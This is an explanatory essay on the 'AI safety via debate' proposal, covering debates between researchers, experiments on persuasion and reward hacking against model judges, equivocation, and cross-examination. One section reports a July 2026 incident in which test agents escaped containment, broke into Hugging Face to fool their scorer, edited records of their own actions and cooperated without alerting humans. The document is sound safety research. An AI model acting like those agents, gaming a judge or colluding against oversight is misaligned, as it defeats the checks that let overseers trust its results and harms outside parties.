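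Christiano disagreed with Cohen's claim that if debate carries no risk of catastrophe, people can try it and tinker until it gives useful answers. He thought that a scheme like debate is unlikely to be safe unless it is also about as capable as the alternatives, because people would use the honest answers to keep a malicious system in check. He doubted that the issue mattered much in practice, since if an AI system in your laboratory could easily kill you to win a debate, somebody else's has probably already killed you for your money. Cohen thought that one or two leading projects might have months, or more than a year, in which nobody else had a system that dangerous.

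Christiano and Cohen disagreed more deeply about whether a capable opponent makes debate safe. Christiano held that capable debaters keep each other in check, so an attacker goes unchecked only if its opponent is too weak. Cohen compared two such debaters to equally matched people shooting at the same basket from opposite ends of the three-point line. The hope is that the balls collide above the hoop and bounce away each time, but if the shot isn't too difficult and both keep shooting, one eventually goes in. By this analogy, a debate between two systems that would both kill you if they could is dangerous however evenly matched they are.

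Cohen's comparison fits if both debaters are trying to escape and nothing rewards blocking, but in a debate, blocking is supposed to be the winning move. The dispute therefore depends on whether a debater can win by exposing an attack, a claim Christiano had not endorsed two years earlier. By 2025 the same doubt had returned in a discussion of a safety case for debate, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A sceptic expected the two debaters, the model standing in for the judge, or all three together to persuade a person to let them out. One of the safety case's authors conceded that its argument was weakest on keeping the set-up intact in use. The author replied on collusion that a debater that deliberately leaves a flaw unmentioned is passing up reward, so if developers could verify that trying other strategies would bring no significant gain, they would have some evidence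 that the debaters were not colluding. Nobody yet knew whether any method of verifying this would work.

### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In 2018 this was a thought experiment. Since then, AI agents have repeatedly reached outside the tests that were supposed to contain them. In the largest known case, in July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research examined the episode on site at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

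OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had described similar incidents and that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

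Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, although early reports had said they were stealing solutions to the test. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour classed about 60% as mainly after the scorer and about 30% as mainly after solutions or other agents' records. This is the closest parallel to a debater attacking the judge, because many of the agents tried to succeed by targeting the scorer that would judge them. The parallel applies to much of the proposal, since a model would judge most debates in training.

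Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as set, which put them in the position of a debater with no winning argument. The developers of the test estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of its targets. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds but rarely held back because of it. Some that believed they had already disqualified themselves agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results would help the others.

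Those sacrifices bear on whether Bob would expose Alice. The proposal relies on each debater wanting to win more than anything else, but these agents, most of them copies of one model, gave up chances of passing their own tests to help other copies. An analysis of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what the others were doing, and none that did. The case does not test debate, however, because no agent stood to gain by reporting another, whereas a debater that reports an attack is supposed to win. One researcher also told the investigators that the agents had received some training in working together, which may explain part of the cooperation. An experiment that rewarded one copy for exposing another's attack would be much better evidence, in either direction.

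The episode provides little evidence about mind hacks, because the agents attacked software. They altered the records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, but the changes that the investigators found were small tests, and the stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not a person. The agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people, and the examples were mild, such as giving a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, another vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security), and the first dropped the idea.

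Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Their review covered 7 to 13 July, but OpenAI has described agents using unauthorised message boards in training since May and breaking into OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and one of its write-ups did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have.

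## Whether training for persuasion favours the truth

A debater can mislead a judge without any mind hack. A confident tone, a well-chosen fact or an argument that only looks complete may be enough. The judge still weighs the arguments, but training rewards the debaters for convincing the judge, and a convincing answer can be wrong. Irving and colleagues raise this worry in Section 5.10 of the 2018 paper, "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!", where they admit that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds much like training it to deceive.

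Section 5.10 mostly explains why an obvious repair, rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest, would make things worse. Neither debater would gain by exposing a shared lie, which would bring back the danger of collusion that the zero-sum rule is meant to prevent.

Irving and colleagues add that other methods share this problem. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system towards whatever earns a reward, had already produced systems that exploited flaws in their reward functions. This suggests that a fair test would compare debate with ordinary training on human approval, which also rewards convincing answers and has no opponent to object to them. Debate is an improvement if it misleads judges less than that training does.

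Much depends on whether the judge punishes lies that the opponent has exposed. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters will learn to convince by revealing subtle arguments and not by "misleading salesmanship". They suggest telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour whenever the other debater reveals it, even if the original question then goes unanswered. But they recognise that the judge may find this hard. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, Bob should lose, but the judge may be tempted to keep believing the convincing one.

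Worley doubted that a judge could punish lying reliably, but training may not need a reliable judge. Training averages over many debates, so a judge who punishes lies only somewhat more often than honest statements still pushes the debaters towards honesty. The method fails where the judge favours lies more often than the truth. A commenter on OpenAI's 2019 debate experiments worried that developers might not notice such a failure. Developers can check debate only on questions they can answer some other way, and a debater that has learned to convince people may argue honestly on those questions and dishonestly on the rest.

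### When persuasive powers cancel

Vaniver thought that teaching AI systems to persuade people was dangerous, but that having them argue against each other made it somewhat safer. If both systems are equally clever, any superhuman persuasiveness should cancel out, leaving only the advantage of arguing for the truth.

This argument requires the debaters to be equally strong, and Irving and colleagues accept that a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Self-play mostly prevents this imbalance. But the argument also requires that extra skill help the honest debater at least as much as it helps the liar, which self-play does not guarantee.

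As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the judge sides with the more forceful case. The evidence gives the honest debater 3 points and the liar 1 point. Both debaters are equally skilled, which adds *s* points to each case.

| Skill *s* | Honest debater, 3 + *s* | Liar who gains as much from skill, 1 + *s* | Liar who gains more from skill, 1 + 1.5*s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
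| 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | 10 |

When skill helps both sides equally, the honest debater stays 2 points ahead at every skill level. When each unit of skill is worth 50% more to the liar, the honest debater's lead shrinks to zero at *s* = 4, and beyond that the liar wins, even though the two are equally skilled in every row. Skill might instead be worth more to the honest debater, because skill at finding flaws is most useful against a case that has them, and the lead would then grow. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is in effect a conjecture that skill favours the honest debater in this way. The cancelling argument therefore assumes the paper's central claim and adds no support to it.

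Luck also affects who wins. Suppose the honest debater keeps the lead of 2 points, but the judge's impression of that lead varies between debates with a standard deviation of 1 point. The honest debater then wins about 98% of the time. If brilliant rhetoric on both sides raises the standard deviation to 10 points, that falls to about 58%. Training over thousands of debates would still reward honesty, but someone who relied on the verdict of a single debate to make a decision would do little better than by tossing a coin.

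Skill in debate may help liars more than honest debaters. An honest debater has to argue for the truth, whereas a liar can search all the false answers for the one that suits the judge best. Vaniver noticed something like this when playing the cat-or-dog game. In one round the photograph showed a tortoiseshell cat, and Vaniver, arguing honestly, told the judge that dogs never have that colouring. The argument worked, but a judge who knew nothing about coat colours could have believed an invented fact stated with the same confidence, and revealing a pixel would not have disproved it. Vaniver also feared that a liar could make five arguments when the honest debater could disprove only one.

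In 2019, Irving told the Future of Life Institute about a related difficulty he had in an informal debate about quantum computing. He was arguing for the truth, and the judge misunderstood his framing of the question early on. Nobody noticed, so Irving's case looked harder to make than it was. He concluded that debaters should know more about what the judge is thinking, for example from comments the judge makes during the debate. The interviewer, Lucas Perry, pointed out that debaters could use this knowledge to exploit the judge's biases.

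Irving agreed and called the right balance an open question. Telling the debaters more about the judge makes them play better, but it may also show them how to attack the judge. If debate is safe only when the designers hide information from the debaters, he said, then perhaps nobody should use it, because it may not hold up against very strong systems. He wanted experiments to give the debaters as much information as possible and test whether honesty still won. Hiding information would be difficult in training anyway, since debaters can learn the model judge's weaknesses from its verdicts.

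### Ngo's case and Yudkowsky's reply

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo once thought debate impractical because debates between people are a poor guide to the truth. In *Why I'm excited about Debate*, Ngo (2021) explained why he changed his mind. In human debates, small errors usually go unpunished, so inaccuracies pile up. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters explore only one line of argument, and whoever loses it loses the whole debate. Ngo compared this to a debate in which each side can consult a large team of experts before every statement. The opponent will probably catch any error, and the error is probably deliberate, so it is reasonable to punish it with defeat. An honest debater will sometimes lose through bad luck, but AI systems can repeat a debate many times.

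Ngo also drew on the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, who argue that human reasoning evolved so that people could justify themselves to others and evaluate what others told them. If so, reasoning developed in a contest of persuasion, yet people can do science with it. Ngo took this to suggest that debate could lead towards the truth even if the training incentives are not quite right. Debate also only has to be good enough to detect a disaster in order to prevent one. Ngo conceded that thousands of years of human debate had produced little knowledge outside mathematics until people began to test predictions, and suggested letting AI debaters make predictions too.

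Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, disputed the evolutionary argument first. He argued that the ability to make a new kind of argument brings no advantage until listeners can be swayed by it, and that being the first to find such arguments compelling does not help anyone win debates. Something other than winning must therefore have made people responsive to better arguments. If arguments served only to persuade, the ones that sway people would be arbitrary, and nobody could use them to build a spaceship. Ngo agreed, and explained that listeners had been trying to tell good arguments from bad ones all along. This weakens the analogy as support for debate, because if reasoning tracks the truth thanks to discerning listeners, a debate can only exploit the discernment its judge already has.

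Yudkowsky's second reply described the High-Rated Sentence Producer, an AI system that produces sentences for a person to rate from 1 to 100 for how good and useful they seem. Yudkowsky argued that people's ability to recognise a good argument evolved against human persuaders, so a system that searches much harder for highly rated sentences will find ones that this ability cannot handle. Yudkowsky was nearly certain that a strong enough search would "break the brain" of the rater, even though nobody can say in advance how.

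The reasoning has a simple mathematical form. Let *V* be the true value of a sentence, *U* its rating, and *D* = *U* − *V* the error in the rating. Choosing the sentence with the highest *U* selects for high *V* and also for high *D*. If *V* and *D* are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected true value of a sentence with rating *u* is

E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u* · var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*D*)).

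If the true value and the rating error both have a variance of 1, a sentence that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. If the variance of the error is 10, a sentence that scores 11 has an expected true value of only 1. Even then, the highest-rated sentences are better than average. The danger is greater when some kinds of sentence have much larger rating errors than others, because a wide search for high ratings will tend to select those kinds. Yudkowsky's example was an early search engine that ranked pages by how often they contained the word "omelet". It found recipes until spammers filled their pages with the word.

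Ngo answered, "I think I agree with all of this", and counted it as a reason to use debate, because debate might help people reliably evaluate more complex arguments. Ngo expected debate to fail at some point too, but hoped it would first help researchers find a better way to align AI, and had no strong intuition about whether this hope was justified.

To get around this problem, a commenter called William_S suggested that the system could safely output single steps of a mathematical proof if the person rated each step without seeing the others, because a complicated proof does not need complicated steps. It is unclear how many other kinds of argument can be divided this way. Charlie Steiner objected to the comparison with Go on which Ngo and the 2018 paper rely. The rules of Go settle who has won, and no move can rearrange the board. In a debate, a person has to recognise which argument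 is better, and a search for winning arguments will find any weaknesses that person has.

Yudkowsky's sentence producer has no opponent, whereas in a debate Bob can point out where Alice's argument looks better than it is, which makes the judge's assessment of her more accurate. But Bob is also searching for statements that the judge will rate highly, and the judge misrates some of those too. Adding Bob therefore helps only if he removes more error than he adds. Ngo and Yudkowsky broadly agreed that stronger optimisation helps up to a point and then does harm. For debate to be useful, the opponent has to delay that point long enough for the debaters to do valuable work.

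### Persuasion with and without an opponent

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran the first large test of debate with language models. The questions came from a reading test about science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, which only the debaters could read. Each question had one right answer and one plausible wrong one, and each debater had to defend the answer it was given. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked exact quotations. After three rounds, and at most 900 words in all, the judge chose an answer.

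Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser defends an assigned answer and the judge may ask questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. The researchers also asked judges to answer without help, which amounts to guessing between two options.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

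Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the advisers were, mainly through best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N versions of its argument and a second model, which cannot see the story, picks the one the judge is most likely to find convincing. They ran a tournament among 20 debaters and rated each by how often it persuaded the judge, GPT-4-Turbo. Debaters were more successful when defending correct answers, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. In debates between copies of the same model, the judge was therefore more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

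In consultancy, by contrast, selecting for persuasiveness helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one, and the judge's accuracy fell. In terms of the invented example, skill helped the honest side more than the liar only when there was an opponent. This difference is the best evidence for debate from that period, and it answers the simplest form of the worry, that more persuasive debaters must make the judge less accurate.

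However, the conditions were favourable. A quotation the judge knows is genuine is hard to argue against, and many questions offer no comparable evidence. Choosing the best of 16 drafts also optimises for persuasiveness much less than training does. Even at this level of optimisation, model judges favoured longer arguments so strongly that Khan and colleagues imposed strict word limits.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) later reported a result that points the same way. The models were most persuasive when they defended positions they held, and the researchers took this to support the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The result supports only the narrower claim that models argue more persuasively for what they believe. A model that believes something false would have the same advantage when defending it, and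 training could teach a debater to argue just as well for positions it does not hold.

Large experiments on people also find that accuracy falls when a persuasive system has no opponent. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 participants, covering 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to their instructions up to 27%. The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

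Those methods worked largely by getting the models to supply more information. This should worry anyone who relies on an opponent to protect against false claims, because answering a false claim usually takes longer than making one. If each side has the same number of words, a debater that makes many claims can leave the other without room to answer them all, as Vaniver feared. The 2018 proposal addresses this by allowing an honest debater to win by refuting a single claim, but this works only if the judge follows that rule.

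### Optimising against a judge in 2026

Khan and colleagues measured how often the judge was right, but for a training method it matters more whether the system that gives the answers becomes more accurate. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this in 2026, again using best-of-N sampling as a low-compute stand-in for training. Its main debater was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judges were weaker models. One copy of the debater, the proposer, answered a question. Another, the critic, attacked the answer, and in some versions the proposer wrote a rebuttal. The 28 questions covered competitive programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs.

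For each question, the researchers spent about $500 generating 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. They could then calculate what would happen if the proposer, the critic or both chose the statements that did best with the judge.

When the proposer had no critic and was optimised to choose answers that the judge was likelier to accept, its success with the judge on the programming questions rose and its accuracy fell, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. On the visual puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so optimising for a weak judge's approval does not always reduce accuracy. With a critic, accuracy on the programming questions no longer fell. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on the formal proofs.

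Optimising the critic as well, by selecting it for beating the answer, made no significant difference on average. The improvement came from having a critic, even one only instructed to attack the answer. This result gives little support to the 2018 proposal's reliance on self-play. Arcadia Alignment cautions that the questions may have been too easy, or the optimisation too weak, for a stronger critic to matter. Best-of-N sampling also treats each question separately, so it cannot find a trick that fools the judge on every question, as full training might.

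One of the published critiques shows that a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. The task was to calculate the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a network with *N* arms of length *M*. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the one sample answer. A weak critic tested the formula on two arms of length 1 and calculated an answer of 6, which matched the formula. The judge still gave the proposer's program a 59% chance of being right. When a stronger critic tested the same case and said that the answer was 4, the judge's estimate fell to zero.

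The formula is wrong, but so is the stronger critic's answer. The network is three points in a row, and the walker starts in the middle. The first step reaches one end. From there the walker returns to the middle, where it has an even chance of reaching the other end or going back and having to try again. Getting from one end to the other takes four steps on average, so the correct total is five. The critic persuaded the judge with an incorrect calculation that happened to disagree with the formula. A similar mistake could lead the judge to reject a correct program.

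Full training has produced this kind of failure. Wells and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B, as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, with a much smaller model as the judge. The proposer became more accurate than it did without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to call the solution correct at first and then denounce it in the last statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The published comparison uses a single run of each version.

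The roles are part of the problem, because the critic is rewarded when the judge rejects a solution and so has to mislead the judge whenever the solution is right. The original proposal avoids this by letting each debater choose its own answer. When Wells and colleagues let both debaters offer solutions, the two often gave essentially the same one and then agreed or argued about trivial details. Wei Dai had asked in 2018 what strong debaters would debate in that situation.

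In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report the most demanding test so far, which they ran at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training. In the debate version, the same model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

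Without a critic, the proposer quickly learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less reliable. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The proposer's peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between rewarding a weak judge's approval and rewarding correct answers. It also held up better when the prompts encouraged misaligned behaviour. The proposer learned to exploit a still weaker judge faster, but adding a rebuttal made up for this.

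These gains required a limit on the critic's length. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers penalised critiques that ran over the limit, and limits of up to 150 words worked. They believe that debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them. By the standard Irving set in 2019, this dependence on restrictions is a bad sign. The length limit also prevents an honest critic from explaining a complicated error in full, and a stronger system might find a way to exploit the judge that doesn't involve length.

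Kenton and colleagues consider the modest gain in peak accuracy less important than accuracy staying near its peak afterward. They chose mathematics because an answer key let them measure how far the judge's beliefs were from the truth. Developers without an answer key would see only the rising reward and could not tell when to stop training. Developers most need debate for tasks that have no answer key, such as open-ended research and difficult value judgments, where a critic can seldom settle the matter by exposing a mistake in a calculation.

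## Words whose meaning shifts during the debate

A critic can expose a mistake in a calculation because the calculation means only one thing. Ordinary sentences often allow two readings, and a debater can equivocate by defending one reading and drawing a conclusion from the other. Suppose Alice has to defend the false claim that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four. She says that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. Both counts are right if "between" includes the end points, but adding them gives the right total only if the ranges share no number. Alice has counted 5 twice. Barnes and colleagues, who ran OpenAI's debate experiments in late 2019, use a very similar debate to explain the problem.

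Equivocation differs from lying, vagueness and sincere misunderstanding. A plain lie has one meaning, which is false. If Alice says that there are two primes above 5 and no higher than 10, Bob asks her to name them and wins. Vague words such as "warm" have no sharp boundary, which makes equivocation easier, but a speaker can still use them consistently. In a sincere misunderstanding, the speaker means one thing throughout and the listener hears another, but unlike an equivocator, the speaker will gladly clear it up.

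In the general pattern that Barnes and colleagues describe, Alice argues that X is true and that X implies Y, so Y is true. But X is ambiguous. On one reading it is true but does not imply Y, and on the other it implies Y but is false. If Bob disputes that X is true, Alice says she meant the first reading. If he disputes that X implies Y, she says she meant the second.

Equivocation is an old trick, but it is especially dangerous in a debate that follows a single line of argument. A reader of an essay can compare the two uses of a word, but the judge of such a debate decides on the last narrow point and may never compare them. "AI safety via debate" argued in 2018 that if a debater's best objection fails, the weaker ones would have failed too. Equivocation breaks that inference, because each of Bob's objections fails on its own even though no single reading of X could survive both.

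### Light grey and medium grey

Vaniver raised a related problem in May 2018 after playing the cat-or-dog game. Vaniver thought the one pixel each player may reveal works against large lies but not against many small ones.

Suppose Alice is lying and calls a light grey pixel medium grey. Bob can reveal the pixel, but a judge who sees one grey dot with nothing to compare it to can't tell which description is right. Bob can also reveal only one pixel, so if he reveals this one, he can't expose her if she later calls a white pixel black. So he doesn't challenge the grey pixel, and she can misdescribe many others by about as much. Vaniver suggested that a liar could do this systematically by making the smallest change to the photograph that turns it into a picture of the other animal, then describing the altered picture faithfully. Every statement would be slightly wrong, but not wrong enough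 to settle the debate.

These small lies rely on the vagueness of "grey" and don't require using the word in two senses. Vaniver's other example involves what a pixel represents. In one game, a player revealed a pixel that was supposed to belong to the animal's pupil. Its brightness was about 64 on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white, which is rather light for a pupil. The opponent revealed the pixel next to it, at about 8. The first player had told the truth about the colour but was wrong about the part of the eye. Players can also agree that a spot is dark but disagree about whether it is a nose or chest fur, and no single pixel settles the question.

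Wei Dai replied that debaters should report only objective measurements, such as the red, green and blue values of a pixel. A judge could rule against debaters who described subjective impressions, and they would learn to stop. The honest debater could also raise its chance of winning by listing many values. This would be enough for training, even if the values did not prove that the other side was lying.

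Vaniver answered that people use subjective words because they compress information. If both debaters recited every pixel of the image, the honest one would certainly win, since the judge could check one pixel from each account. But debate is meant for cases where the judge's time is scarce, and a photograph of 300 by 200 pixels contains 180,000 colour values, which would take 50 hours to absorb at one per second.

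Wei Dai's rule solves the problem of the grey pixel. If Alice has to give a number, a revealed pixel with a different number proves her wrong, however small the gap. The rule does not help with the nose, where Wei Dai thought the judge must know enough about the subject to assess the inference. An honest debater could sometimes supply that knowledge, for instance by pointing to a section of a textbook, but Wei Dai was not sure what to do when that was impossible.

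### Definitions that the judge can look up

In his 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving argued that an honest debater can keep pinning the liar down to concrete statements, including statements about what words mean. If a debater defines NP as the class of problems a fast randomised computer can solve, the opponent points to the correct definition on Wikipedia, the judge reads it, and the debate is over. A liar can therefore depart only slightly from the truth.

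The appendix to Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* includes an example of this method, a debate about how fast quantum computers can solve Boolean satisfiability. This is the problem of deciding whether any setting of *N* true-or-false inputs makes a given logical circuit output "true". The debaters, Red and Blue, had the same knowledge of quantum computing. Red had to lie, and claimed that a known algorithm needs only about *N*² steps. Blue said that the time almost certainly grows exponentially. A judge from outside the field could ask questions throughout, and each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia.

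Red described a process that starts with every input set to zero, lets the state slowly "diffuse", and keeps checking it. When Blue asked for details, Red gave a formula for the "amplitude flow" from the starting state to the solution. Amplitudes are numbers whose squares give the probabilities of a quantum system's possible states. Blue objected that "amplitude flow" had no precise meaning and asked for the matrix, the table of numbers that defines exactly what one step does. Red said it was too large to write down. Blue replied that an exact account of the flow, which Red claimed to have given, would have been equivalent to the matrix.

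Red then committed to a definition in which each step takes a small amount of amplitude from the starting state and adds the same amount to the solution. Blue now had something to refute, and quoted Wikipedia's statement that the probabilities of all outcomes must sum to 1. Moving equal amounts of amplitude preserves the sum of the amplitudes, but generally not the sum of their squares, which are the probabilities. If the amplitudes are 0.1 and about 0.995, their squares add up to 1. Move 0.001 from the larger to the smaller and the squares add up to about 0.998. Red replied that a measurement after each step would restore the total, and Blue answered that the laws of physics must hold before the measurement too. The debate then reached its word limit.

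All the judges picked Blue, including several who saw only the finished transcript. However, Blue made a mistake in the decisive calculation, adding the small amount to both states although Red's rule subtracts it from one of them, and Red did not object. The contradiction remains after the mistake is corrected, but the judge had admitted at one point that much of the argument was "over my head". Irving and Askell present the debate as an illustration, not as data.

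Quantum mechanics also suits this method unusually well. No debater can change the single public definition of "unitary", the technical word for a step that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. But debaters often have to discuss things that no reference work defines, such as a phrase one of them coined two statements earlier.

The same debate contains an accidental misunderstanding. Blue said that quantum computers can't solve a certain version of the problem. This confused the judge, who had thought that they could and that the dispute was about how long it takes. The debaters explained that by "can solve" they both meant "can solve in time *N*²". Neither side gained from the confusion, so one question cleared it up.

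An earlier debate, on whether the problem classes P and BPP are probably equal, had gone worse. In that debate, which Irving described to the Future of Life Institute, nobody corrected the judge's misreading of the question, and the judge picked the liar. To prevent this, the researchers let the judge ask questions throughout the quantum debate. Such questions help when the speakers want the judge to understand them, but a debater who is equivocating can answer with whichever meaning is convenient at that moment.

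### What dishonest debaters did in 2019

Barnes and colleagues tested debate on short, tricky physics puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Unlike the judges, the debaters understood the physics. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other used any means to defend a worse one. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

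At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters. This did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. The dishonest debater dodged questions. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice froze unevenly, so that its density varied. The other side pretended not to know what "the density varying" meant and asked a question of its own. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. Dishonest debaters also won by choosing a framework that divided the problem in a misleading way, then making claims that were individually true.

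The researchers then imposed more structure. In each round, each debater supports a position with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and then objects to parts of the other's argument. The other side can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate based on the last round. To make the test harder, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

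These rules stopped debaters from changing the subject, but they made equivocation easier. Nobody can define an unfamiliar concept precisely in 250 characters, and each new round drops some of the context that would show what a phrase meant. Barnes and colleagues found that even "the displacement due to the iceberg" had many reasonable meanings. Any difference between them could decide whether a claim was true. The iceberg might or might not include its air bubble. Its displacement might be the volume of ice under the water or the volume of water that its weight pushes aside, and might even include the air it displaces above the water.

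Several obvious remedies failed. A judge can't just punish ambiguity, because the honest debater will inevitably say ambiguous things too. The honest debater can ask what the other side meant, or explain that the meaning has changed, but both take up the judge's limited attention, and explaining did not work reliably in practice. Barnes told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast *AXRP*, that she had also considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but gave up because an opponent can take an argument in too many directions. Then a colleague, Chelsea Voss, suggested getting the clarification from a version of the debater that does not know what happened later.

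### Questioning an earlier copy

This became cross-examination, which works in the following way.

1. Bob chooses something that Alice wrote earlier in the debate and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. The system makes a copy of Alice as she was immediately after writing that text. The copy knows nothing of what came later.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
4. Bob can ask the question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to use.
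5. Bob can show the judge the question and the answer in place of an argument of his own.

Bob questions copies of Alice outside the main debate, so the judge spends no time on their answers unless Bob quotes them. A copy does not know whether Bob will attack Alice's first premise or her second, so it can't choose the meaning that would help her. If the copies all give the same answer, Alice has in effect committed herself to a definition; otherwise, Bob can show the judge the contradiction.

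In the version of the ice puzzle that Barnes and colleagues analyse, an iceberg with an air bubble floats in a full tub. Alice, the dishonest debater, argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Suppose the iceberg contains 900 grams of ice and a 200-cubic-centimetre bubble wholly below the waterline. Air weighs almost nothing, and a floating object displaces its own weight of water, so the total volume below the waterline is 900 cubic centimetres before and after the air escapes.

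| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Before | After | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the water spill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice and air below the waterline | 900 cm³ | 900 cm³ | No | Yes |
| Only the ice below the waterline | 700 cm³ | 900 cm³ | Yes | No |

Without cross-examination, Bob has to guess which premise to attack. If he denies that the displacement increases, Alice says she meant the ice, and she is right that more of it is now under water. If he denies that an increase would make the water spill, she says anything that pushes aside more water raises the level, which is true of the ice and air together. Bob can protest that she is using two meanings, but the judge has to keep both branches in mind and work out why they conflict.

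With cross-examination, Bob first asks a copy of Alice, taken just after she made the argument, whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, Bob attacks the second premise, because the additional ice under water has replaced the air and the tub does not overflow. If the copy says ice and air, he attacks the first premise, because that total has not changed. In both cases he quotes the answer, so the judge has one short point to decide. If the copy evades the question, Bob rephrases it and, if that fails, shows the judge the evasion. The same method settles the debate about primes. In the researchers' version, the copy answers that "between 5 and 10" means above 5 and up to 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the claim that there are two is false.

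Asking the same question repeatedly exposes a debater whose copies try to keep both meanings open. If each copy picks one of the two meanings at random, ten copies will give both answers 99.8% of the time. If they favour one meaning nine times out of ten, Bob gets contradictory answers from ten copies about 65% of the time. To avoid this, a debater has to settle on one meaning.

The theory gives a more general reason to expect this rule to help. Suppose Alice lies about the result of a computation with 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, and the machine's memory is too large to describe fully in the debate. She describes its contents at the start, halfway and at the end, and Bob has to say which half contains the error. Many exact states fit her loose description of the midpoint, so after a few rounds she can always find one that suits whichever half Bob picks. With cross-examination, Bob can ask copies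 of her from the start of the debate about individual bits of the midpoint. Their answers fix one exact state, so she can no longer shift the error between halves. After *n* halvings (30 for a computation of about a billion steps), only one step remains, and the judge can check it.

In the complexity-theory analogy, this expands the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are so long that checking one can take exponential time. As in the 2018 argument, the debaters in the proof can do computations that no real system could.

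### Where cross-examination may fail

The evidence that the rule helps people is thin. Barnes and colleagues wrote that it seemed promising in several practical examples, but they published no win rates and did not report reaching their target of 90%. They could not copy people, so they had to approximate the rule. In one version, if Alice answers a question in a way Bob did not expect, the two return to the relevant statement, Alice commits to an answer, and they replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

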